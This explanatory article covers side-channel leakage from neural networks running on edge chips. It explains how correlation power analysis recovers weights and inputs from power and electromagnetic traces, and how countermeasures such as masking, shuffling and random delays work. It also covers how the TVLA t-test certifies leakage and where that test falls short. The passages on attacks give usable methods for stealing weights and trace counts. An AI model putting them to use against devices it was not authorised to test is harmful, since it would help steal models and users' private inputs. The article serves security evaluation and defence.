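# Leakage testing and security certification of embedded machine learning

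## Neural networks on physical devices and how they leak

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts using example data. Manufacturers increasingly run trained networks on chips inside cameras, cars, watches and drones instead of in data centres. Engineers call these products edge devices because they process data close to the sensor that collects it. Running the network on the device reduces delay and keeps the user's recordings off the internet, but it also gives anyone who buys the device a physical copy of the weights.

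The buyer usually cannot read out the network's weights, since no interface exposes them and the manufacturer can disable the chip's debug port. But a working chip draws current, gives off electromagnetic radiation and takes time, and all three vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Physical by-products that depend on the data in this way are called side channels. Cryptographers have studied them since the 1990s, often to find out whether an attacker can extract the keys from smart cards, and have developed leakage tests and attack ratings. Researchers now apply the same methods to neural networks. The methods do not carry over perfectly, partly because a cryptographic key must be exactly right to decrypt anything, while a copied network may work about as well as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong.

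### Why owners and users want protection

The company that trained the network has paid for data, computing time and expert work. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), an early demonstration of weight theft from microcontrollers, gives two reasons why a competitor might steal the network instead of training its own. The competitor may not have the training data, and modern networks have so many design settings that matching a well-tuned one is hard.

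Leakage can also expose a network's inputs, which are what users care about. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, reconstructed private images and audio from voltage fluctuations on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can configure. With a single voltage recording per input, the reconstructions were recognised with up to 96% accuracy. Meyers built the voltage sensors from the FPGA's own logic, so the attack didn't require attaching a probe. On an FPGA shared by several cloud customers, one customer could reconstruct another's inputs in the same way.

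A stolen model also helps with later attacks. An attacker with a copy can search offline for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network give a wrong answer, and then try them on the real product. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues note in *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models* that precise knowledge of the model can also reveal something about its training data, which is serious if the data came from patients.

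### What the chip computes

Inference means running a trained network on a new input. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function $f$:

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The activation function has to be non-linear, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and in a classifier the last layer gives a score for each possible answer.

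Nearly all of the computation is in the sum, which the chip builds up one product at a time. Each step is a multiply-and-accumulate operation, $z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i$, starting from zero. With inputs 2 and 5, weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 1, the running total goes from 0 to 6 to 1, the bias raises it to 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. These partial sums matter to an attacker because each one combines a secret weight with an input the attacker may know. Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture, so a single inference uses the same secret weight many times.

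A microcontroller, the small general-purpose processor in most cheap electronics, performs these operations more or less in sequence. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a hardware block with many multipliers that work at the same time. Its power use at any instant is the total over all of them, which makes any one weight harder to pick out. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack on a grid of multipliers. The attackers recovered weights that the chip had processed in parallel by analysing them one after another, which reduced the noise at each step. Another attack, on a highly parallel accelerator, worked only for filters with one input channel and one output channel.

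Number formats also vary. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Designers of small devices often prefer 16-bit floating point or 8-bit integers to save memory and energy, and a binary network allows only the weights −1 and 1. The format determines how many values an attacker has to consider for each weight, which is 256 for 8 bits and about four billion for 32 bits. It also determines how coarsely the chip rounds. In 16-bit floating point, the next number after 1 is about 1.001 and the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding a very small product to a large partial sum may leave the sum unchanged.

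### Why power use depends on data

Digital chips consist of transistors that switch between two states, and each switch moves a little electric charge. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for the power that goes into switching:

$$P_{\text{dynamic}} = \alpha C V^2 f$$

Here $C$ is the capacitance that the circuit has to charge, $V$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $\alpha$ the share of the circuit that is switching. Only $\alpha$ depends much on the data. In an example from *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011), more transistors may switch when a processor adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00.

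Attackers rarely know the circuit well enough to calculate $\alpha$, so they approximate it with the Hamming weight or the Hamming distance. The Hamming weight is the number of ones in a binary value, which is 4 for 10110010. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when one value replaces another in a register, which is 5 when 11011001 replaces 10110010.

An attacker can record the power use by putting a small resistor in the supply line and measuring the voltage across it with an oscilloscope, or by holding an electromagnetic probe near the chip. A trace is a recording of one execution, stored as a series of samples. Recording for one millisecond at five million samples per second gives a trace of 5,000 samples.

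Some properties of a network are visible to the naked eye in a trace. On an 8-bit microcontroller, Batina and colleagues could count the neurons in a layer and tell the activation functions apart by their duration, which was about 6 microseconds for ReLU, 185 for tanh and 814 for softmax (which turns final scores into probabilities). Differences caused by data values are much fainter. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces of a smart card running the AES cipher and sorted them by the value of one internal bit. At the relevant instant, the average power was 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a spread (standard deviation) of about 10 units in each group. It is therefore almost impossible to infer the bit from one trace. Averaging about 2,000 traces in each group reduces the uncertainty in the difference to roughly 0.3 units, which makes the 5-unit gap unmistakable.

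### How an attacker tests a guess

Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses this faint dependence to check guesses about the weights. The attacker runs the device on known inputs, predicts the power each run should use for every candidate weight, and finds the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a chip that multiplies each input by a secret weight of 3. The predictions are the Hamming weights of the products.

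| Known input | Measured power | Predicted, weight 1 | Predicted, weight 3 | Predicted, weight 5 | Predicted, weight 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 41 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation with measurement** | | 0.14 | 0.99 | −0.27 | −0.28 |

The correct guess stands out, and the attacker did not need to know how much power each bit uses, because correlation does not depend on scale. Real traces are far noisier, so the attacker needs thousands of them. However, doubling a binary number only shifts its bits to the left, so a candidate weight of 6 would produce the same predictions as 3. The attacker would need another value, such as a later partial sum, to tell the two weights apart.

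Brier, Clavier and Olivier, of the smart-card maker Gemplus, set out correlation power analysis (CPA) in their 2004 paper *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*. They modelled power as $W = aH + b$, where $H$ is the Hamming distance, $a$ is a constant and $b$ is everything else, including noise. If a guess about an $m$-bit word has $k$ wrong bits, the correlation shrinks by the factor $(m-2k)/m$, so one wrong bit in eight reduces it by a quarter. CPA is practical because the attacker can work on one small piece of the secret at a time. A 16-byte AES key takes 16 searches through 256 candidates each, instead of one infeasible search through $2^{128}$.

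The same approach can recover a network's weights layer by layer. Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can calculate that layer's outputs and use them as the known inputs for the second. Batina and colleagues recovered weights to about two decimal places this way, with 1,000 traces per experiment. They argued that networks could be easier targets than ciphers because small errors in the recovered weights do little harm.

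*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the attacker. In noise-free simulations, recovering an AES key took fewer than ten traces, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image network exactly. Rounding makes neighbouring candidate weights give identical results, and an error in one weight spoils the predictions for later weights. A copy that only had to work as well as the original needed 5,000 traces. That number rose steeply with depth, and even 200,000 noise-free traces were not enough for ResNet-18, a common network with 21 layers by the paper's count. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

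That last figure depends on how well the attacker models the chip. *Kraken* (2026) reports that roughly 100,000 to 300,000 electromagnetic traces measured on a graphics processor were enough to recover first-layer weights, whereas an earlier attack had needed millions. The improvement came from predicting the joint activity of 32 threads that run in step, instead of one thread. The trace count from one attack is therefore a poor guide to how many traces the next will need. However, first layers are easier to recover than later ones, and nobody in this literature has yet used CPA to recover a complete trained model of realistic depth from an edge device.

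### Masking, shuffling and random delays

Designers of cryptographic chips have several defences, and three of them recur in work on neural networks.

Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares, so that no single share depends on the value. To hide the number 100, for example, a chip working modulo 256 can draw a random 77 and store the pair (177, 77), then draw 200 on the next run and store (44, 200). Subtracting the second share from the first gives 100 each time, but an attacker has to combine measurements of both shares to recover it. Kocher and colleagues cite a result that in noisy conditions, for certain kinds of leakage, the number of traces an attack needs grows exponentially with the number of shares.

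Shuffling performs independent operations in a new random order on each run. A layer might compute its neurons in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 the first time and 2, 4, 1, 3 the next. A random delay inserts idle time so that the same operation no longer occurs at the same point in every trace. For example, the device might wait 3 clock cycles before a multiplication in one run and 11 in another.

Both of these only blur the signal. Kocher and colleagues estimate that making an operation's timing $k$ times harder to predict raises the number of traces an attacker needs only about $k$-fold, whereas adding enough electrical noise to cut the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $k$ raises it $k^2$-fold. Signal processing can also sometimes realign delayed traces. *BlackJack* (2023), a hardware design that shuffles neural network operations on small devices, reduced a stolen network's accuracy to 11.7%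 in one case. However, that test used a replica of the 2018 attack, and an attacker who knows about the shuffling could adapt. Brier and colleagues considered no single countermeasure safe by itself but found combinations of two or more very effective in practice.

### Smart cards and the evaluation laboratories

A smart card is a plastic card with a chip that holds a secret key. Banks and telephone companies give these cards to customers, some of whom would profit from extracting the key. An edge model faces much the same risk, because the person holding the device it runs on may be an attacker.

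Power analysis became public in June 1998. The Australian Financial Review broke the story on 6 June, warning of a "ruinous security problem", and the industry was alarmed, according to SecureIDNews' *A new license fee for every smart card?* (2005). Three days later, Kocher announced in *Differential Power Analysis* (1998), a post to a cryptography mailing list, that details were online. His company had by then worked with card vendors on the problem for a year and a half, according to Cryptography Research's *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis and Related Attacks*. The full paper, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products.

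*Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016) traces the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, to three earlier standards: an American one, a Canadian one, and a European one that France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK developed in the early 1990s. In an independent evaluation, the vendor builds the product, an outside laboratory examines it, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work. Germany's security agency, BSI (1999), certified a Philips smart-card chip this way, and a separate company, debis Systemhaus, did the laboratory work.

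Power analysis changed how cards had to be examined. A flawless implementation of a strong cipher could still leak its key, and reading the design could not settle whether it did. Someone had to measure the chip on a bench and try to break it, which took skills and equipment that a bank buying cards was unlikely to have. Vendors also had reason to keep design details from customers and competitors. Cryptography Research later set up a power-analysis testing programme through approved independent laboratories. In Help Net Security's *Security systems expert Cryptography Research introduces new testing program*, the company's smart-card manager cites the advantage that manufacturers would disclose sensitive information only to the laboratories.

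Kocher and colleagues, who invented power analysis, warned in their 1999 paper that several vulnerable products had already passed outside reviews. The reviewers had processed their measurements naively, which let random timing hide the leak. Kocher's team recommended that laboratories be able to switch off such timing defences during certification tests.

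## How the standard leakage test works

A laboratory that tests a chip by attacking it learns little about the attacks it did not try. Researchers keep publishing new attacks, so testers have more to try and need more skill. At a 2011 workshop on the problem held by NIST, the US standards agency, engineers from Kocher's company, Cryptography Research, proposed a less demanding kind of test. Their paper, *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2011), suggested checking whether a chip's power use depends on the data it processes, without trying to recover the key. The method, now called test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), has become the most widely used leakage test for cryptographic chips, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 includes a version of it.

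### Collecting two groups of traces

The original procedure for the AES cipher uses one published key throughout and compares two groups of traces, a design called fixed-versus-random. For the first group, the chip encrypts the same 16-byte input repeatedly. For the second, it starts from sixteen zero bytes and uses each output as the next input. These inputs look random, but any laboratory can reproduce them. If power use did not depend on the data, the two groups would look alike apart from noise.

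Goodwill and colleagues searched for a constant input that produces zero bytes at certain points midway through the encryption. A zero byte has a Hamming weight of 0, while random bytes average 4, so the fixed group should stand out at those points.

The tester mixes fixed-input and random-input measurements instead of recording one group after the other. Chips and oscilloscopes warm up during a session, which slowly shifts the readings. If all the fixed-input traces came from the morning and all the random-input traces from the afternoon, this drift would look like a leak. Many testers now choose the input type at random, with equal odds, before each measurement.

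The vendor has to supply a device that accepts the test inputs and, ideally, outputs a trigger signal at the start of each encryption. Without a good trigger, the laboratory aligns the traces by matching their shapes, so that sample 2,000, for example, refers to the same moment of the encryption in every trace. If the alignment remains poor, the laboratory may collect more traces to compensate.

In the fixed-versus-random comparison, only the middle third of the encryption counts towards the result, because the chip handles the input and output themselves at the beginning and end. These differ between the groups even on a perfectly protected chip, and an attacker often knows them anyway.

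### Welch's t-test

At each sample position, the tester averages the two groups and compares the gap between the averages with the noise. Welch's t-test, a standard statistical test that allows the groups to differ in size and spread, turns this comparison into a number:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{s_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's mean, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of traces. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far apart the two means typically fall by chance. A value of $t$ above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage.

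Suppose the means differ by 0.05 and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 traces per group, the standard error is about 0.014 and $t$ is about 3.5, so the sample passes. With 20,000 traces per group, the standard error falls to 0.01 and $t$ rises to 5.0, so the same chip fails. The difference in Kocher's smart card demonstration was much easier to detect. It was half the standard deviation, so $t$ is roughly 16 in magnitude with 2,000 traces per group.

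### How many traces the test needs

Only the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation matters here, so statisticians combine the two into a standardised difference, $d$. It is 0.05 in the first example and 0.5 for Kocher's smart card. With $n$ traces in each group, $t$ comes out on average at

$$t \approx d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

Setting this equal to 4.5 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 4.5^2}{d^2} = \frac{40.5}{d^2}$$

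With that many traces, the measured $t$ exceeds 4.5, and the tester detects the leak, only about half the time. To detect it 95% of the time, the tester needs an average $t$ of about 6.14, which takes $75.5/d^2$ traces.

| Standardised difference $d$ | Traces per group, even chance | Traces per group, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 162 | 302 |
| 0.1 | 4,050 | 7,550 |
| 0.04 | 25,300 | 47,200 |
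| 0.01 | 405,000 | 755,000 |
| 0.001 | 40.5 million | 75.5 million |

The 2011 proposal contains no calculation of this kind. Mather, Oswald and colleagues later examined how reliably the t-test and two tests from information theory find leaks of a given size.

The relevant row of the table depends on how small a leak an attacker can exploit. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, attacked AES on three easy targets (two microcontrollers and a radio-tag chip) and measured $d$ at the samples where the attack recovered the key. The smallest values were between 0.04 and 0.06, and the medians between 0.09 and 0.17. Tens of thousands of traces are enough to find leaks of that size. But they also cite attacks on masked hardware that succeeded with up to 500 million traces, and they argue that testers should take differences as small as 0.001 seriously. Goodwill's team recorded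 20 traces per second from an FPGA. At that rate, it would take about 47 days to collect the 81 million traces needed for an even chance of detecting a leak of $d = 0.001$.

### False alarms in long traces

With a threshold below 4.5, the test would find leaks sooner but would also fail more chips that do not leak. Even without a leak, the two means differ slightly by chance. If the groups are large, $t$ then follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1, and the probability that it falls above 4.5 or below −4.5 is about 6.8 in a million.

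That is tiny for one sample, but the tester calculates $t$ at every sample in the trace. If the samples are independent and each has a false-alarm probability $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm among $m$ samples is $1-(1-p)^m$. This is about 3% for a trace of 5,000 samples and 49% for 100,000 samples, a length that Whitnall and Oswald consider typical of software. A trace of a million samples will almost certainly contain a false alarm, and about seven on average.

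The original procedure therefore requires two independent experiments. A chip fails only if $t$ passes the threshold at the same sample, and in the same direction, both times. This rules out most chance peaks, because only a real leak should reliably reappear in the same place. The probability that two chance peaks coincide at any one sample is $p^2/2$, or about 2.3 in a hundred billion. Even with a million samples, a chip that does not leak would fail only about once in 43,000 tests.

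This protection makes the test less sensitive. For the leak with $d = 0.05$ and 20,000 traces per group, $t$ averages 5.0 in a single test, and the tester finds the leak about 69% of the time. If the tester splits the same traces into two experiments, $t$ averages 3.5 in each, and both values exceed 4.5 only about 3% of the time.

Whitnall and Oswald recommend a Bonferroni correction instead. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole trace, divides it by the number of samples, and sets the threshold to give each sample the resulting rate. For a 5% rate over a million samples, the threshold rises to about 5.45. A test then needs about $59/d^2$ traces per group for a 50% chance of detection, compared with $102/d^2$ in total for the two experiments. Part of this reduction comes from accepting more false alarms. But even with a threshold of 6.7, which makes false alarms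 about as rare as repeating the experiment does, a single test needs only about $89/d^2$.

The verdict depends on the most extreme value in the trace. In *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues gave this kind of decision a firmer statistical basis. They also adopted Higher Criticism, a method that pools evidence from many moderately large values and can therefore detect leakage spread thinly over a trace.

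The calculations above assume that samples are independent. Bronchain, Schneider and Standaert, in *Multi-Tuple Leakage Detection and the Dependent Signal Issue*, found that samples are often dependent in practice, which makes results harder to interpret. An oscilloscope usually takes several samples per clock cycle, and neighbouring samples resemble each other. A million samples therefore give fewer than a million independent chances of a false alarm, but it is hard to say how many fewer.

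### The first three devices

Goodwill and colleagues tried their procedure on three AES devices. A smart card without countermeasures failed after four minutes of measurement, with $t$ reaching 74.9. An unprotected FPGA failed after 50 minutes, with $t$ peaking at 190. A masked version on the same type of FPGA passed with 216,000 traces, and its highest $t$ was 3.94.

The pass is weaker evidence than it appears, because the masked device never went through the fixed-versus-random comparison. Its mode of use did not allow repeated encryptions of the same input under the same key, so the testers had to use what they called leakage tests for varying data. These tests sort the random-input traces by a known internal value, such as one bit in the seventh round of the cipher, and compare the two groups. Each test can find only leakage related to the value it sorts by.

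On the unprotected FPGA, $t$ never reached 4.5 when the testers sorted traces by bits of a round's output or of the output of the cipher's substitution step. It reached 24 when they sorted by bits that changed between a round's input and its output. A tester who had sorted only by output bits would therefore have passed an unprotected chip. The difference makes sense for hardware that overwrites one value with the next in a register, since its power use follows the Hamming distance between the two values.

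### Comparing two constant inputs

*From Improved Leakage Detection to the Detection of Points of Interests* (Durvaux and Standaert, 2015) proposed comparing two constant inputs with each other. This fixed-versus-fixed design usually needs fewer traces than comparing a constant input with random ones. Power use across random inputs averages out to a middle value, so a constant input can differ from that average by only about half as much as two extreme inputs can differ from each other.

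A chip might leak the Hamming weight of one byte, with noise of 10 units. If one group of traces uses a constant byte of 255 and the other uses random bytes, the average weights are 8 and 4, and the tester needs about 256 traces per group for an even chance of detection. If the second group uses a constant byte of 0 instead, the difference doubles to 8 and about 63 traces per group are enough. If the tester picks both constant bytes at random, the squared difference is on average only twice that of the fixed-versus-random test, which roughly halves the number of traces needed.

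Both designs can miss a leak if the two groups of inputs produce the same average leakage. The byte 15 has a Hamming weight of 4, the same as the average for random bytes, so a fixed-versus-random test on it would find no difference in means. Comparing 15 with 240, which also has a weight of 4, would find none either. This is rarely a serious problem in a cipher, because the cipher scrambles each input into many internal values, some of which are likely to differ widely between the groups. Repeating the test with different inputs also increases confidence in a pass, as Shelton, Regazzoni and colleagues (2021) note in *ROSITA*.

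### Testing masked devices

A comparison of means cannot find a leak if the countermeasure makes the means equal, as masking is supposed to do. Suppose a chip stores a secret bit as two random shares and draws one unit of power for each share that is a 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the chip draws 0 or 2 units. If the secret is 1, the shares are (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the chip always draws 1 unit. The average is 1 unit in both cases, so a first-order test finds no leak, however many traces the tester collects.

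The spread still differs, so the tester subtracts the group's mean from each sample, squares the result and runs the same t-test on the squares. Without noise, the squares in the example average 1 for a secret of 0 and 0 for a secret of 1. *Leakage Assessment Methodology* (Schneider and Moradi, 2015) explains how to run such tests at any order, with third powers for the third order, fourth powers for the fourth and so on. Its formulas also let a computer update the result as each trace arrives, without going back through earlier ones.

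If the chip handles the two shares at different moments, no single sample depends on both. The tester then has to subtract the means and multiply pairs of samples. A trace of 5,000 samples contains about 12.5 million pairs. With a threshold of 4.5, about 85 of them would give false alarms. Moos, Wegener and Moradi warn in *DL-LA* that combining more samples soon becomes impractical unless the tester knows where in the trace to look.

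Squaring also amplifies the noise. The table compares the masked bit above with an unmasked bit whose value changes the power by one unit. It lists the number of traces per group needed for a 50% chance of detection.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Unmasked bit, first-order test | Masked bit, second-order test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 162 |
| 3 | 365 | 7,290 |
| 10 | 4,050 | 818,000 |

Masking makes detecting the leak take about 200 times as much effort when the noise is 10 units, but only four times as much when it is 1 unit. Masking therefore gives little protection on a chip with little noise.

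### What a fail and a pass mean

A failed test shows that power use depends on the data somewhere in the computation. Shelton and colleagues warn that a failure reveals little about whether anyone could exploit the leak. The leak may be in the middle of the encryption, where each internal value depends on so much of the key that an attacker cannot guess the key one byte at a time.

Jun and Rohatgi (2013), two of the test's inventors, pointed out that a fail is more useful to the chip's designers because it reveals leaks that their countermeasures have left behind. Masking that is correct on paper often leaks in practice, for example when a processor overwrites one share with the other in the same register. The number of bits that change is then the Hamming weight of the secret. *ROSITA* automatically looks for such leaks in a simulation of the masked software and rewrites the instructions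 that cause them. In tests on a real processor, this reduced the number of leaking points from 31 to none in an AES implementation, and from 238 to one in another cipher, ChaCha.

A pass is harder to interpret, because a statistical test can fail to find a difference but cannot prove that there is none. Goodwill's team therefore went too far in writing that if the groups do not differ, leakage is "either not present or is suppressed". With 10,000 traces per group, a single test would miss a leak of $d = 0.04$ about 95% of the time, although Whitnall and Oswald's attacks exploited leaks of about that size. *ROSITA*'s clean AES result came from a million traces. If these were split evenly between the groups, the test would more likely than not have missed a leak at a single sample with $d$ below about 0.009.

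*Confident Leakage Assessment*, by Bache, Plump and Güneysu, proposes using confidence intervals to show how large a leak could be, given the measurements. If 10,000 traces per group show no difference at a given sample, the 95% interval for $d$ runs from about −0.028 to 0.028. With a million traces per group, it is ten times narrower. A buyer who knows that attackers can exploit differences of 0.04 could use these intervals to judge whether a leak that large is plausible. A "pass" reported without a trace count is nearly useless for this purpose.

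More traces do not help if the device leaks under conditions the test does not cover. Whitnall and Oswald compare this to coverage in software testing, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. A leakage test may use a single key and one constant input out of an enormous number of possibilities, and it may measure power but not electromagnetic emissions. The t-test also examines each sample separately and works poorly on badly aligned traces.

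### Standaert's criticism and the replies

A chip can pass the test with 100,000 traces and still be broken with far fewer. Standaert (2017) constructed an example in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*. It resembles the two-share chip above, but with four, eight or twelve shares and very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1). The power is then always close to a whole number, which is even if the secret bit is 0 and odd if it is 1, so an attacker can read the secret from one trace.

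The t-test needs far more traces because, with four shares, the mean, the variance and the average third power are the same for both secrets. The first difference is in the average fourth power, which is about 4 for a secret of 0 and 1 for a secret of 1. In Standaert's simulation, the fourth-order test needed a couple of hundred traces to detect this difference with confidence, and the number grew exponentially as he added shares. Applying the formula for $t$ to a noise-free version gives about 108 traces per group for four shares and about 14,000 for eight, while the attacker still needs only one trace.

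Proofs that masking works assume that the shares leak independently and that the measurements are noisy enough. The t-test can check the independence by finding the lowest order at which the secret becomes visible, which Standaert calls the security order. It does not check the noise, so a chip with a high security order can still reveal its secret immediately.

Standaert did not accuse any evaluation laboratory of misusing the test, and he acknowledged that the research papers on masked hardware had claimed only a security order. He also noted that the limitation was not entirely new, since early work on the method had warned that an RSA implementation with randomised values could pass the t-test and still be open to attacks that recover the key from very few traces.

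Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism and tried to improve the tests. Moos and colleagues agree that testing each order separately can miss leaks when noise is low. They call the chi-squared test, which compares whole distributions, a useful complement, and they propose training a neural network to tell the two groups apart.

There is less agreement about whether detection is easier than attack. Bronchain and colleagues list speed among the reasons for the t-test's popularity, while Whitnall and Oswald expect attacks to need fewer traces because an attacker can tailor the method to one weakness. They calculate that, at error rates of 5%, finding a single leaky sample among 100,000 takes about 110,000 traces in total if $d = 0.04$ and about 180 million if $d = 0.001$. The two views are compatible if speed means the laboratory's total effort, since one t-test can replace a long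 series of attacks. But Whitnall and Oswald are right that the number of traces needed for detection does not measure how well a device resists attack.

Standaert proposed using the t-test only to find the security order and measuring the noise separately. An evaluator who knows the random shares can also speed up the search by averaging all traces with the same shares before raising the samples to a power. In his simulations, a tenfold drop in the signal-to-noise ratio then required only about ten times as many traces, whereas without the averaging it would have required about 10,000 times as many for four shares. An attacker doesn't know the shares and can't do this averaging, so the resulting trace count is even less informative about how difficult an attack would be. To estimate that difficulty, the evaluator has to combine the security order with the measured noise.

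## Applying the test to neural network inference

A laboratory that tests an AES chip keeps the key constant and varies the input. It can test a neural network the same way by keeping the weights constant, but this test covers only some of the information that may need protection. The user's input may be as secret as the weights, and the manufacturer may also want to hide the layer structure. A network also takes far longer to run than a cipher, so the tester has to decide how much of each run to record.

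Researchers have formed the two groups of traces in three ways. The input test compares a fixed input with random inputs while keeping the weights the same. The weight test compares a fixed weight with random ones while keeping the input the same. The single-input test changes only one of the network's inputs, such as one pixel of an image.

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. A chip loads a weight from memory and multiplies it by an input. At each step, it uses power in proportion to the Hamming weight of the value it handles. The table lists the average Hamming weights when the random values are whole numbers from 0 to 7.

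| Step | Weight 3, input 5 | Weight 3, random inputs | Random weights, input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the weight | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Multiply | 4 | 2.125 | 2.5 |

With random inputs, the tester sees a difference only in the multiplication. With random weights, both steps differ.

### Constant weights, random inputs

A statistical test tries to refute a null hypothesis. For the input test, this is that the chip's average power at every moment is the same for the constant input as for random inputs. The power at one sample has a part $g(w)$ that depends only on the weights, a part $h(w,x)$ that also depends on the input, and noise. If $x_0$ is the constant input and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random inputs $X$, the expected difference between the groups is

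$$\big(g(w) + h(w,x_0)\big) - \big(g(w) + \mathbb{E}[h(w,X)]\big) = h(w,x_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(w,X)]$$

The term $g(w)$ cancels, so the test cannot detect the loading of constant weights, however many traces the tester collects.

CPA cannot exploit the loading either, because it relies on predictions that change from run to run. But an attacker with a second chip of the same type could load it with known weights, record the power consumption for each Hamming weight, and compare these measurements with the target chip's. If an 8-bit weight is found to have a Hamming weight of 2, the number of candidates falls from 256 to 28.

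The layer structure also cancels out, because both groups run the same layers in the same order. Yet Batina's team could count neurons by eye, and Meyers used power traces to work out an FPGA accelerator's folding, which is how neurons and inputs share hardware over time. A leakage test for structure would have to compare two different networks. Their run times would almost always differ, so the device would fail the test, but the result wouldn't show how much an attacker could learn.

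Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, ran the input test on Google's Edge TPU, an NPU that computes with 8-bit integers. They used an unprotected two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits and collected 100,000 traces in total. The peak $t$ was 155 in the first layer and 312 in the second, or differences between the group means of about one and two standard deviations. A dozen traces per group would be enough to detect the larger difference.

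Their defence trains several interchangeable versions of each layer, and the device picks one at random on each run. With two versions, the peak $t$ fell to 101 in the second layer but only to 152 in the first. Since $t$ grows with the square root of the trace count, a tester would need about nine times as many traces to reach the original peak in the second layer, but only 4% more in the first.

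Kurian and colleagues attribute the first layer's result to leakage of the input itself. This is plausible, but the input test cannot confirm it because the first layer handles both the raw input and products that depend on the weights. In EfficientNet, a larger image network, three versions cut the first layer's peak by 71%, so input leakage does not dominate every first layer. A weight test would help separate the two effects.

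With eight very different versions, $t$ fell below 4.5 for most of the second layer's samples and peaked only slightly above it. However, this test used 20,000 traces, while the earlier tests used 100,000. With 100,000 traces, a $t$ of 4.5 would grow to about 10, and the first layer's peak of 42 to about 94.

### Constant input, random weights

The null hypothesis of the weight test is that average power does not depend on the value of the chosen weight. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this test on Nvidia's Jetson GPUs to find when each weight leaks, before attacking them with CPA. They kept the inputs constant and set all weights except one to zero. The remaining weight had a fixed value in one group of traces and a new random value for each trace in the other. With 30,000 traces, $t$ passed 4.5 near the start of the convolution.

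Setting the other weights to zero removes much of the competing activity. This helps locate a leak but also makes it easier to detect than in a real network, so the trace count is weak evidence about the finished product.

Changing weights is also slow. Nvidia's TensorRT software has to create a new GPU session each time, whereas the fixed group can keep using the same one. A tester who restarts the session only for the random group could mistake the effects of the restart for a leak. Horvath and colleagues confirmed the leaks by correlating the traces with predicted values for several weights. On a finished product, the manufacturer may have blocked changes to the weights, in which case the laboratory needs a special sample.

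The random weights should also resemble trained ones. According to *Kraken*, every weight in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, is smaller than 1 in magnitude. Half of the bit patterns in its 16-bit number format represent magnitudes of 1 or more, so a tester who drew random bits would often test the chip on weights the model never uses.

*Kraken* applied both tests to this model on a desktop graphics card, with an antenna at distances such as 25 and 100 cm. The input test used 50,000 traces and produced large peaks throughout the trace, while the weight test used 300,000 traces. These results do not show that inputs leak more than weights, because the input test changed every input and repeated each one 32 times in a batch, while the weight test changed only one of about a billion weights.

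The weight test misses leakage of the input, which is constant, and of any weight that the tester did not change. It can also miss a leak in the multiplication if the chosen input is zero, because the product is then zero for every weight. ReLU can also keep a difference from reaching later layers, because it replaces every negative sum with zero. Repeating the test with several non-zero inputs reduces both risks.

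### Changing a single input

In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) tested one neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image. They changed only the first pixel and took the other 783 from a fixed picture of a digit. In one version, the pixel had a constant value in one group of traces and a random value between 0 and 1 in the other. In another, it had a different constant value in each group. They alternated between the groups and collected 25,000 traces for each.

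The null hypothesis is that the measurements do not depend on this one pixel. If the test fails, the cause must be the pixel, its product with the first weight, or a later partial sum that includes this product. This result is much more specific than a failed input test, and the tester does not have to change any weights. But a pass covers only one of the 784 inputs. Leakage that depends on the other weights alone is the same in both groups and cancels, as it does in the input test.

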